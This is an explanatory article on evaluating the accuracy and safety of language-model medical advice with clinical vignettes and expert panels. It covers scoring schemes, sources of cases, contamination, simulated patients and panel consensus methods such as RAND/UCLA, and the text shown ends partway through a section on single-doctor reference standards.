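# Evaluating the accuracy and safety of medical answers from language models with clinical vignettes and expert panels

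## What an evaluation with clinical vignettes and expert panels consists of

Evaluation with clinical vignettes and expert panels tests the medical advice given by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A clinical vignette is a short written description of a real or invented patient. Researchers give the vignette to a model, and an expert panel of two or more clinicians judges the model's answer or decides beforehand what it should contain. The results matter outside research because both physicians and patients use these models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of American physicians who do so at 66%. Many people in the field regard grading by doctors who don't know who or what wrote an answer as the best test of a model's clinical reasoning, as Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues observe in *Scaling Clinical Judgment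 to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026).

Every evaluation with clinical vignettes and expert panels needs a case, an answer from the model, a standard of correctness and a score. An invented example shows how they fit together.

### One case from start to score

Suppose the vignette reads as follows.

> A 58-year-old woman has had an aching jaw for two days. The ache comes on when she climbs the stairs and fades when she sits down. This morning she also felt sick. She takes a tablet for high blood pressure. She asks whether she should see her dentist.

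Suppose the model's answer gives a strained jaw joint as the most likely cause, with advice to eat soft food, take ibuprofen, see a dentist within the week, and call a doctor if she gets chest pain. The answer is polite, clear and plausible.

To score the response, graders need a reference answer, which is the answer or range of answers that counts as correct. For this woman, it is fairly easy to write. *Differential Diagnosis of Orofacial and Jaw Pain* (Abboud, Sella Tunis and colleagues, 2026), a clinical review for physicians, lists jaw pain on exertion, especially with nausea, as a warning sign of cardiac ischemia, meaning that too little blood is reaching the heart muscle. It recommends sending such patients immediately to an emergency department or a cardiologist for a heart tracing and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The reference answer is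 therefore "emergency department, now". It is based on what she has reported, so it would still be correct if she turned out to have only a sore jaw.

The score depends on the scheme. One common choice is the triage level, which is how soon and where a patient should be seen. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, recommend three levels: emergency, non-emergency and self-care. A dental appointment within the week is non-emergency care, so the model's advice is one level too low. This is under-triage, and it earns 0 out of 1. (Sending someone to the emergency department with a mouth ulcer would be over-triage.)

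A second scheme uses a Likert scale, an ordered rating scale that might run from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A grader could reasonably give the reply 5 for clarity and 2 for accuracy, but averaging the two to 3.5 would hide the low accuracy score. Researchers could instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached: 5 points for sending her to emergency care, 3 for naming the heart as a possible cause, and 2 for listing the symptoms that mean she should call an ambulance. The reply earns nothing on the first two criteria. The grader has to decide whether "ring a doctor if you get chest pain" deserves any of the last 2 points.

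### The two jobs of a panel

Doctors can decide what a good answer to the jaw case would be before anyone runs the model, and they can mark the model's answer afterwards. The phrase "expert evaluation" covers both, so readers of a paper can easily be unsure which one the experts did.

Wu and colleagues used doctors mainly to set the standard for judging answers. Their benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 cases adapted from real requests by primary care doctors for a specialist's advice. For each case, the researchers listed things a doctor might do, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. The lists contained 4,249 options in total. Three physicians independently rated every option on a nine-point scale of appropriateness, and they could mark options as acceptable alternatives to one another. Software built on language models then scored each model's free-text answers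 by matching them to the rated options.

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, a study from Rwanda, six doctors graded 506 answers, some written by local clinicians and some by five language models. The doctors saw the vignette alongside each answer, and the researchers paid them about nine US dollars per answer.

The terms can mislead even when a study keeps the jobs separate. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), which introduced Google's medical model Med-PaLM, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues had one panel of clinicians write what they called expert reference answers to 140 health questions from the public. A different panel graded both these answers and the models' answers without knowing their source. The graders found 92.9% of the clinicians' answers in line with scientific consensus, against 92.6% of Med-PaLM's. The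 clinicians' answers were therefore a human baseline for comparison, and the graders relied on their own judgment of what was correct.

The distinction matters because a panel's error can affect many more scores than a grader's. If the panel wrongly decides that the woman's jaw pain can wait for the dentist, every model that sends her to hospital loses the point each time the test is run, whereas a grader who misreads one reply gets only that score wrong. Without a written reference answer, disagreement between graders is also hard to interpret. If one doctor gives the jaw reply a 2 and another gives it a 4, they may disagree about how urgent exertional jaw pain is, or they may agree about the urgency but differ over how much credit the line on chest pain deserves, and we can't tell which from the marks alone.

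A written reference answer removes some of this ambiguity, but it is still the view of particular doctors. In Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers*, an independent panel of physicians wrote new solutions to an existing set of vignettes, and the researchers found that medical opinion varied significantly between groups of doctors.

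### Why researchers use panels at all

A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam using its answer key. Singhal and colleagues point out that such exams are easier than practice because experts compile the vignettes and pick ones that have a generally preferred answer, which not every medical decision has. Free-text advice has no answer key. Software can count how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, but this count can't distinguish "go to the hospital, not the dentist" from "go to the dentist, not the hospital", because both contain the same words.

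There also isn't always one right reply to compare an answer with. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, does not match answers against a single reference because several responses may be clinically appropriate at the same point in a consultation. One doctor might insist that the woman with the jaw ache call an ambulance, and another might let a neighbor drive her. A fair standard has to accept both replies and still reject the dental appointment, and setting that standard takes clinical judgment.

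Medicine had a version of this problem long before language models. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) explains that most conditions have no single error-free test, so researchers who need a final diagnosis for each patient sometimes have a group of experts decide it from all the available results. The paper examines 81 studies that did so. Of the 63 that reported the size of the panel, 29 used two experts and 18 used three, and 67 of the 81 left out key information about how the panel worked. Those panels did have more information than the five sentences of the jaw vignette. Most saw the patient's history or examination findings, about half saw imaging, and in roughly a quarter of the studies they knew something of what happened to the patient later.

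### Raters who agree and are wrong

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters score the same answers. Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure. A study can have high inter-rater reliability but low validity.

Suppose three dentists each give the reply about the strained jaw joint 5 out of 5 for accuracy. If the woman was a real patient and a troponin test that evening showed a heart attack, all three scores are wrong despite the perfect agreement. Adding seven more dentists who shared their view would make the result look more reliable, but it would still be wrong.

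This mistake is plausible. *Facial pain of cardiac origin* (Franco, Siqueira and Mansur, 2006) describes a 50-year-old woman with excruciating facial pain that came on with exertion. After repeated visits to emergency departments, she saw a dentist for a suspected jaw-joint disorder. The dental examination led to the same diagnosis, and she reached a cardiologist partly because someone noticed that the pain began in her chest. This is a single case with no measure of agreement between raters, but it shows how a wrong answer can look reasonable to several clinicians in a row.

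Shared assumptions can also produce agreement. In *Reply to Schouten et al*, part of an exchange about a vignette study of chronic pain, the researchers concede that their expert panel and the diagnostic criteria under test drew on the same ideas about pain, which may have inflated the agreement between them. Doctors and language models also share ideas, since both learn from the medical literature. Without some outside check, it is hard to say how much this affects model evaluations.

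The troponin result in the example is such a check. It is a gold standard in the strict sense, meaning the best available evidence of what was true of the patient. Some writers use the term more loosely. Kopka and Feufel apply it to the solution that physicians assign to a vignette, and Buckley and colleagues report that many apply it to blinded grading by physicians. Both of these are expert opinion, though possibly very good opinion, so a reader who sees "gold standard" in this literature has to look up which kind of evidence it refers to.

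### Where the method came from

Around 2000, researchers studying quality of care were using vignettes to test doctors. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports a trial in which 20 physicians at two US veterans' medical centers responded to written cases and were scored on criteria from national guidelines and local expert panels. The researchers also compared the vignette results with how the same doctors handled trained actors. In 2015, an audit applied the method to symptom checkers, the apps and websites that suggest a diagnosis and advise users where to seek care. According to Kopka and Feufel, the auditors took 45 vignettes, 15 for each of three triage levels. Two physicians rated each case independently and discussed their disagreements, and then an unrelated researcher entered the cases into the apps. The 23 apps gave the correct diagnosis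 in 34% of 770 evaluations, according to the systematic review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. Most later audits copied the procedure. The output of an app that picks from a fixed list needs little interpretation, but language models write prose, and clinicians moved to grading the output itself with the Med-PaLM ratings, first posted in late 2022 and published in 2023. They judged 29.7% of answers from Flan-PaLM, the general model on which Med-PaLM was built, as potentially harmful, compared with 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers and 5.7% of clinicians' answers. Since 2025, evaluations have shifted toward large benchmarks for which physicians write or check the criteria in advance. These include NOHARM and HealthBench, which *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes as 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with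 its own physician-written rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026) adds 2,500 open-ended Chinese cases from 36 specialties.

### What researchers usually evaluate, with whom and how

The large benchmarks are not typical. The best guide to ordinary practice is *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026). It is a scoping review, meaning that it maps what researchers have done without rating the quality of their work, and it covers 71 studies in which people evaluated health answers from language models. The search went back to 2016, but the earliest eligible study dates from 2023, and 70 of the 71 tested some version of ChatGPT. In the title, "reliability" means the trustworthiness of the answers, not agreement between raters.

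The review sorts what the studies measured into six qualities: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Accuracy was the most common, with 45 studies by the review's count assessing factual correctness and only 12 assessing whether an answer could do harm. In the other 59, a grader might have marked the advice to the woman with the jaw ache as inaccurate without anyone recording that it could have killed her. The studies also used labels inconsistently. "Usefulness" meant relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in another, and five studies did not define their measures.

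In 51 of the 71 studies, the graders were clinicians from a single specialty. Forty-seven studies had five graders or fewer, and 22 had only one or two, so some panels were a single person. In the jaw case, it would matter whether that person was a cardiologist or an orthodontist. Buckley and colleagues list as an open question whether graders should be average or leading doctors, generalists or subspecialists, and from academic or community practice. Better-known studies also rely on few graders. Buckley and colleagues pooled 9,217 physician scores from seven published studies, several of them in leading journals, and all the scores came from 11 physicians.

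Of the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 24 used a five-point Likert scale and 23 used a rubric the researchers had created themselves. Two used a previously validated instrument, and some others combined several tools. In some studies, clinicians also rated how understandable or empathetic an answer would be for patients. Yang and colleagues see a mismatch between the graders' expertise and that question, and it seems odd not to ask patients. The limitation that the studies themselves reported most often was the graders' subjectivity.

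The review by Yang and colleagues covers only part of the field. It left out studies whose main purpose was to develop or optimize a model, so Med-PaLM is not among the 71. Its search ended in July 2025, too early to include NOHARM and *ClinConsensus*. The counts describe small clinical studies in which a few specialists scored ChatGPT's answers to questions from their own field. Wu and colleagues, by comparison, had 29 board-certified physicians rate the options in NOHARM.

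## Clinical vignettes: where the cases come from and what they leave out

A model that answers 80% of a set of vignettes correctly may not be right for 80% of the people who type in a question about a sore jaw. That depends on how researchers chose the cases, which varies widely between studies.

| Source of the cases | What "80% correct" is a share of | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers or clinicians write them | Situations the writers thought of and found worth testing | People with vague or mixed complaints |
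| Exams and teaching manuals | Problems with an agreed answer, written to test knowledge | People whose problem has no clear answer |
| Published case reports | Illnesses a doctor found interesting enough to publish | People with ordinary illnesses |
| Front-line staff write them | Problems that staff remember and choose to write down | People with forgettable problems, or who never came in |
| Patient records, online posts and chats | Patients of that clinic or users of that site, after the researchers' filtering | People who went elsewhere or asked nobody |

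### What each source selects for

The 45 vignettes in the 2015 audit of symptom checkers came from medical resources such as textbooks, and many later studies reused them. Kopka and Feufel object that clinicians usually write such cases when they already know the diagnosis and test results. They also object that some of the cases describe problems hardly anyone would take to a symptom checker, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which people easily recognize if they have had them before.

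Teaching cases are still used to test recent models. In April 2026, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* reported results for 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Each case supplies the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results. A high score would show that a model can reason from a complete file, but few members of the public have one.

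Case reports tend to describe unusual cases. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, turned 1,407 reports from the first half of 2025 into multiple-choice questions that follow a patient from first visit to long-term care. One case begins with a 30-year-old woman whose knee has hurt for two years. The cause is a malignant bone tumor, which is rare among people with knee pain, and it spreads to her spine. The researchers sorted the reports into 72 groups of diseases and aimed for 20 cases from each, favoring different diseases within a group so that common conditions would not dominate. This is a sensible way to look for gaps in a model's knowledge, but it gives a rare group of diseases the same weight as a common one, so the overall score isn't an accuracy rate for any actual group of patients.

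Cases written by front-line staff, such as those that nurses in Kenya wrote for a comparison of models with clinicians, stay closer to daily work, though someone coming up with a case will probably think of a striking one. Records and messages from real patients avoid that problem, but they also come from a particular population. NOHARM's cases, for example, began as requests for a specialist's advice, so a score of 80% would apply only to the minority of patients whose own doctor had a question.

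### How many studies use real patient data

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies and found that only 5%, about 26 studies, used data from the care of real patients. According to the preprint, *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, the rest relied on material such as exam questions, vignettes written by clinicians and questions from subject experts. Bedi and colleagues compare this to certifying a car for the road with a multiple-choice test.

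Their search ended in February 2024. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) provide a newer and much larger count in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*. They used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published up to September 2025, and found 1,048 with real patient data (23%), 1,857 with simulated scenarios (40%) and 1,704 with exam-style tasks (37%). Only 19 of the 1,048 studies with real patient data were prospective randomized trials.

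The difference between 5% and 23% does not establish that the share has risen, because the two reviews searched differently and may have defined "real" data differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of a single specialty, found that 45 of 187 studies (24%) tested models on real patient data, which is close to the newer figure. Another 48 studies did not describe their methods well enough for the reviewers to tell. Some kinds of task have hardly any such evidence. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a systematic review of AI for medication safety that found one study in a real clinical setting.

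Real data also may not resemble what a chatbot user would write. A hospital record is a clinician's account of a patient, and it already reflects much of the work of sorting out the problem.

### Sampling cases from the situation of interest

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, first chose the situation they wanted to draw conclusions about and then looked for cases. This approach goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's idea of representative design, in which researchers sample test material directly from the setting of interest so that features that occur together in life also occur together in the test. For example, chest pain with breathlessness most likely means a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. A researcher who varies age and symptoms independently loses that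 connection and creates combinations that rarely occur in real patients.

Kopka and colleagues chose to represent laypeople with new symptoms who are deciding whether and where to get care. Earlier studies had used emergency department records, but those cover only people who had already decided to go, and the clinicians who rewrote the records as vignettes may have filtered them. Kopka and colleagues instead collected all 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer questions from the public. Removing duplicates and long posts left 5,388.

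The researchers drew posts at random and excluded those that did not fit the situation, for instance because the writer had already seen a doctor or because the post made no sense without a photograph. To match the complaints that people bring to symptom checkers, they set quotas for 14 groups of symptoms, for example five places for gynecological problems and one for chest pain. It took 526 posts to fill the 45 places. They corrected typing errors and standardized units but otherwise left the wording unchanged. Two physicians then agreed on a triage level for each case.

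In November 2023, Kopka and colleagues gave this set and the 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit to five chatbots: GPT-4, Llama 2, PaLM 2, Pi and Claude 2. The table shows the chatbots' average accuracy.

| Correct triage level | Vignettes from the 2015 audit | Representative vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Non-emergencies | 88.0% | 95.3% |
| Self-care cases | 18.7% | 6.2% |
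| All cases | 57.8% | 67.6% |

On the representative cases, the chatbots scored lower for emergencies and for self-care but higher overall, mainly because the mix of cases was different. The 2015 set has 15 cases at each level. The representative set has only two emergencies, according to a note in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (Kopka and Feufel, 2024), and the percentages in the table fit a split of 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases for the rest. If the chatbots had been as accurate at each level as they were on the 2015 vignettes, they would have got about 1.3 emergencies, 26.4 non-emergencies and 2.4 self-care cases right in the representative set, or 30.2 out of 45 (67%). The different mix is enough to account for nearly all of the ten-point gain.

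The same arithmetic makes the 67.6% less impressive. A program that replied "see a doctor in the next week" to every message would get 30 of the 45 representative cases right, or 66.7%. It would score 33.3% on the 2015 set and miss every emergency in both.

For symptom checkers, the mix of cases explains much less of the difference. Their accuracy was 48.9% on the 2015 vignettes and 67.8% on the representative ones, and reweighting the older result for case mix raises it only to 52%. The vignettes' wording and content may have made a difference, but the older results date from 2020 and the apps may have changed since. The apps' ranking also changed. NHS 111, the British health service's online triage tool, moved from eighth to joint first, and Drugs.com fell from first to seventh. Among the chatbots, Llama 2 rose from fifth to second, but their scores on the representative set ranged only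 from 48.4% to 51.8%, so it is probably best to ignore that change.

The set had only two emergencies, so each chatbot could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. A set like this gives a fair idea of average accuracy but almost no idea of how often a model misses a heart attack. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that their set may contain no rare or atypical cases, and they recommend sampling a separate set for each purpose. A researcher studying missed emergencies would collect many emergency cases, report accuracy on them separately, and weight that accuracy by the true frequency of emergencies in any overall figure.

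These cases represent people who post on Reddit and can wait for a reply, with their complaints adjusted to match those of symptom checker users. People with crushing chest pain are less likely to be among them.

### Hard cases and tidy cases

Difficult cases are useful for testing because easy ones can't separate models that get nearly everything right. But the error rate on a difficult set depends on how difficult the researchers made it. Suppose a model goes wrong in 50 of 1,000 ordinary conversations. A researcher who builds a test from 40 of the failures and 60 of the successes will report an accuracy of 60% for a model that is right 95% of the time.

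Existing benchmarks show gaps of this size. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of four models on HealthBench and on its difficult subset, HealthBench Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.52 on the full benchmark and 0.19 on the subset, and GPT-4o scores 0.32 and 0. None of these scores measures how often a model fails its users. HealthBench Professional, a separate benchmark, also selects for hard cases.

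Removing awkward cases also distorts the score, usually upward. In *LiveClin*, reviewers rejected every question with a possible flaw and kept only those whose answer followed from the information given. This makes the questions fair, but it excludes patients who leave out the decisive detail.

Statistical quality control can do the same thing. Kopka and Feufel proposed dropping any vignette that no test-taker solves, on the grounds that it doesn't help distinguish better test-takers from worse ones. All five chatbots failed the same nine of the 45 representative cases. Without those nine, their average accuracy would have been 84.5% instead of 67.6%. The researchers did keep the full set for language models, because the procedure would have left too few cases. In their 2026 framework, Kopka and Feufel allow unsolved cases to stay if they are plausible and physicians can solve them.

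### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test cases, perhaps with the answers, so the model can score well from memory. The 2015 vignettes have been public for more than a decade, and Kopka and colleagues point out that a model with web access might also look up the solutions. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination because developers seldom disclose their training data in full.

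Yan and colleagues built LiveMedBench to reduce this risk. Every week their software collects cases from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese, and keeps discussions that include a reply from a verified physician. The set reported in February 2026 had 2,756 cases, none older than January 2023. Because each case has a date, the researchers can score a model separately on cases that appeared after its training data ended. If the developer hasn't disclosed when the training data ended, they use the model's release date.

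Of the 38 models in the study, 32 scored lower on these later cases than on the whole set. The drops were small, and the largest was 3.99 percentage points, for Kimi-K2. The comparison may slightly understate the difference because the whole set includes the later cases. Wang and colleagues saw a bigger gap with the case reports in *LiveClin*, where GPT-5 scored 45.0% on reports from before its cutoff and nearly ten points lower on reports from after it.

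Contamination is one explanation for such a gap. Another is that medicine changes, so a model without the latest guidelines gets new cases wrong even if it never memorized an old one. The newer cases might also be harder. Yan and colleagues tried to investigate this by giving six models access to medical literature while they answered cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B, a small model, scored 15.5% on the whole set but 8.7% on the January cases, and the literature brought its January score up to 15.5%. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.2% on the whole set to 36.8% on the January cases, and the literature raised that only to 37.2%.

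Qwen3's recovery with literature access suggests that it lacked knowledge, because a guideline can't restore a memorized answer. But the comparison has no scores with literature access on the older cases, where access might have helped just as much. It remains unclear how much contamination inflates medical scores, and the amount probably differs between models.

The subtitle of *LiveMedBench* describes the benchmark as "contamination-free". The reference list of *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) gives the wording as "contamination-limited" instead, which seems more accurate because a case is new only until the next model trains on it. New cases must therefore be collected continually.

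Even recent cases may be filtered and rewritten before use. In LiveMedBench, a language model extracts the facts about the patient from the discussion. The software discards the case if the patient supplied half or less of the information needed for an answer, or if published evidence contradicts any of the physician's advice. It then rewrites each remaining case as a coherent narrative.

### What the author has already done for the model

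The woman with the aching jaw might really have typed something like "jaw killing me since the weekend, think I'm grinding my teeth again, can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pills?" The vignette's writer left out the tooth grinding, put near the top that the ache comes on when she climbs stairs and stops when she rests, and added the nausea. Making those choices is most of the work of diagnosing her, and only someone who already suspected her heart would have made them. A doctor would have had to ask her several questions first.

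Many vignettes also use clinical language. In the 2015 set, a woman who is getting more breathless has "worsening dyspnea". The case of a man with a swollen eyelid also includes findings from a doctor's examination, which the man could not have reported himself.

Johri, Jeong and colleagues, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, measured how much this help matters. Their method, CRAFT-MD, presents the same case in different forms. They gave each of 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from US medical licensing questions, to a language model that played the patient. It answered questions in lay terms and was supposed to stick to the facts in the vignette. The model under test had to interview this simulated patient and make a diagnosis. The four main models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, all now several generations old.

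Given four answer options, GPT-4 was right in 82.0% of cases when it read the vignette and in 62.7% when it had to hold the conversation. Without the options, those figures fell to 48.6% and 26.4%. The other three models also did worse in conversation.

Johri and colleagues then turned each conversation back into a single paragraph containing only what the simulated patient had revealed. With answer options, this raised GPT-4's score from 62.7% to 66.9%, so about four of the 19 points lost seem to come from having to piece together facts scattered over a dialogue. Most of the other 15 were probably lost because facts never came up or became less precise in lay language. Without answer options, the summary made no significant difference to GPT-4's score.

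If GPT-4 had memorized some of the exam questions, turning them into conversations would remove the familiar wording as well as the author's help, and a difference in accuracy could come from either change. Johri and colleagues ran a test for memorized text and found no overlap with GPT-4's training data, but they note that nobody knows how much memorized text the test misses. For this reason, they also included 100 new, unpublished skin cases.

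A simulated patient is easier to question than a real one because it can draw on the complete vignette and is less likely to leave out a relevant detail, such as that climbing stairs brings on the pain. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested real people in the patient's role. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. The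 researchers collected the data from August to October 2024.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

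When participants described the cases in their own words, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. That was over 20 percentage points lower than when the models were given the vignettes directly. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

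The remaining loss happened between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants chose among them little better than chance, as 38.7% of the conditions they named were relevant. Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. One match was enough for a correct answer, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

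Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated users like those in CRAFT-MD. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. Their performance on a given scenario was only weakly related to real participants' accuracy in choosing the level of care, and unrelated to their accuracy in naming conditions. Models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions also predicted real participants' performance poorly. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. CRAFT-MD may therefore underestimate how much accuracy falls when real people use a model.

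Even the participants in this study had help that a sick person lacks. Their scenario listed the patient's symptoms, medical history and habits, so they only had to decide what to pass on. But they weren't ill, and someone in real pain might take more trouble over the answers. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are old models by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones may not be much better at asking for missing facts. In *LiveMedBench*, which tested models up to GPT-5.2, even the best often gave advice without first seeking the information they lacked. Better questions from the model would address only part of the problem, because users also failed to pick out the right suggestion when the model had made it. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people who use them will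 do any better.

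## How a panel decides what the correct answer is

The woman with the aching jaw was an easy case for a panel because published guidance covers her symptoms, but many cases are harder. For example, five doctors might disagree about a 70-year-old man who felt dizzy for ten minutes this morning and now feels fine. Three would send him to the emergency department, and two would have him see his own doctor tomorrow. Researchers still need a reference answer for him, and that answer depends partly on how they combine the five opinions.

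### Ways to fix a reference answer

Where a guideline covers the case, researchers can deduce the answer from it. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, did this for 30 invented patients. Under the European Society of Cardiology's guideline, a doctor puts each patient into one of three categories of cardiovascular risk. For most people aged 40 to 69, the doctor enters age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure and two cholesterol values into a formula called SCORE2 and compares the result with a threshold for the patient's age. Patients with certain conditions, such as diabetes, go into a category without the formula. Even with these rules, the three senior cardiologists who set the reference answers at first disagreed about 3 of the 30 patients. Two of the vignettes also left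 out the patient's smoking status, which the guideline can't supply.

Without a guideline, researchers need a way to turn differing expert judgments into one, which is called adjudication. The simplest method is a vote. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) had five physicians independently answer yes-or-no questions about 44 invented cases involving patients' right to make their own decisions, and took the majority answer as the standard. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses treatment, and the question is whether the ambulance crew should take him to hospital anyway.

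A majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each doctor is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three doctors and 94% with five. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks don't err independently, so the real gain is smaller. A majority vote also hides how much the doctors disagreed, since a 3–2 split on a yes-or-no question gives the same reference answer as a unanimous vote.

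Discussion can make use of some of that information. For example, one of the doctors who would let the dizzy man wait may have missed that he takes a blood thinner, and may change their mind when told. In the study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, all three cardiologists discussed the three disputed cases until they agreed.

The Delphi method lets experts respond to one another without meeting. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, devised it around 1950 for forecasting. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*. Experts fill in a questionnaire anonymously and explain their answers. They then see how their answers compare with everyone else's, and confirm or revise their own. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing, the experts agree, or the panel completes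 a preset number of rounds.

Researchers can also accept a range of answers. For the dizzy man, they might count both the emergency department and an appointment tomorrow as correct, and only self-care as wrong. This is fairer when a model gives the same answer as the two doctors in the minority, but it makes the test easier. With three triage levels, a model that picks at random is right a third of the time if one level counts as correct and two thirds of the time if two do. Too wide a range could also count a dangerous answer as correct, such as the dental appointment for the woman with the aching jaw.

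### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method combines private ratings with discussion, and has a formal rule for recognizing when experts are too divided to give an answer. RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the 1980s to measure how often patients had procedures they didn't need or missed ones they did. Randomized trials seldom cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so the researchers asked experts to extrapolate from the evidence that existed. NOHARM borrows the method's nine-point scale. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, set out the steps:

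1. The researchers review the evidence and write a list of patient descriptions, each specific enough that one rating fits everyone it covers. Past lists have had from about 200 to over 3,000 entries.
2. The panelists, often nine of them, rate each entry alone at home. A 1 means that the expected harms of the procedure greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the panelist can't judge. Panelists ignore cost and imagine an average patient seeing an average physician in an average hospital.
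3. The panel meets for a day or two under a moderator. Each panelist has a sheet with their own ratings and the spread of everybody's. They discuss mainly the entries they disagree on, and can rewrite an entry if it turns out that they had different patients in mind.
4. The panelists rate every entry again, individually. Nobody has to agree with anybody.
5. The researchers take the median, or middle, rating. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". If the panelists disagree, the procedure is "uncertain" whatever the median.

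A panel of nine is usually said to disagree when at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9. Suppose the doctors' second-round ratings for sending the dizzy man to the emergency department are 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, which on its own would make the referral appropriate. But three ratings are at the low end and six at the high end, so the referral counts as uncertain. If one of the 3s had been a 4, only two ratings would be at the low end and the referral would be appropriate.

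Fitch and colleagues also describe a newer rule that works for panels of any size. Under this rule, a panel disagrees if the spread of its middle ratings exceeds a limit, which rises as the ratings lean toward one end of the scale. In the example, the 30th percentile of the ratings is 4.6 and the 70th is 8.0, so the spread is 3.4. The midpoint between those percentiles is 6.3, which is 1.3 from the center of the scale, so the limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.3, or 4.3. Since the spread is below the limit, the panel does not disagree, and the referral is classified as appropriate from the same nine ratings.

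The two rules rarely conflict. In an early test, they differed on 96 of 5,566 entries, and Fitch and colleagues think the newer rule usually gives the more sensible result. Still, if a paper says only that its panel "used the RAND/UCLA method", readers can't tell how the panel treated its most contested cases.

The choice of panelists probably matters more than the choice of rule. Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest and primary care doctors rate it lowest. They also describe a study that randomly assigned experts to three parallel panels for each of two procedures. The panels agreed well about restoring blood flow to the heart but less than adequately about hysterectomy. Trial evidence was much stronger for the heart procedures, so panels may be least reliable when trial evidence is weak, which is when researchers most need them.

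Some evidence suggests that such panels get things right. In 1984, a panel rated the reasons for carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck, when only one randomized trial existed. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the ratings for 44 of those reasons and refuted none. Those 44 reasons covered about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, so the trials did not check the ratings that apply to most operations.

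### A single doctor as the standard

Using one doctor's opinion as the reference answer is cheaper than any of these procedures. Data from Ferreira Santos and colleagues can show the risks. Besides the three cardiologists on their committee, they recruited three family doctors, three internists and two more cardiologists. Each of these eight clinicians independently sorted the same 30 patients into the three risk categories.

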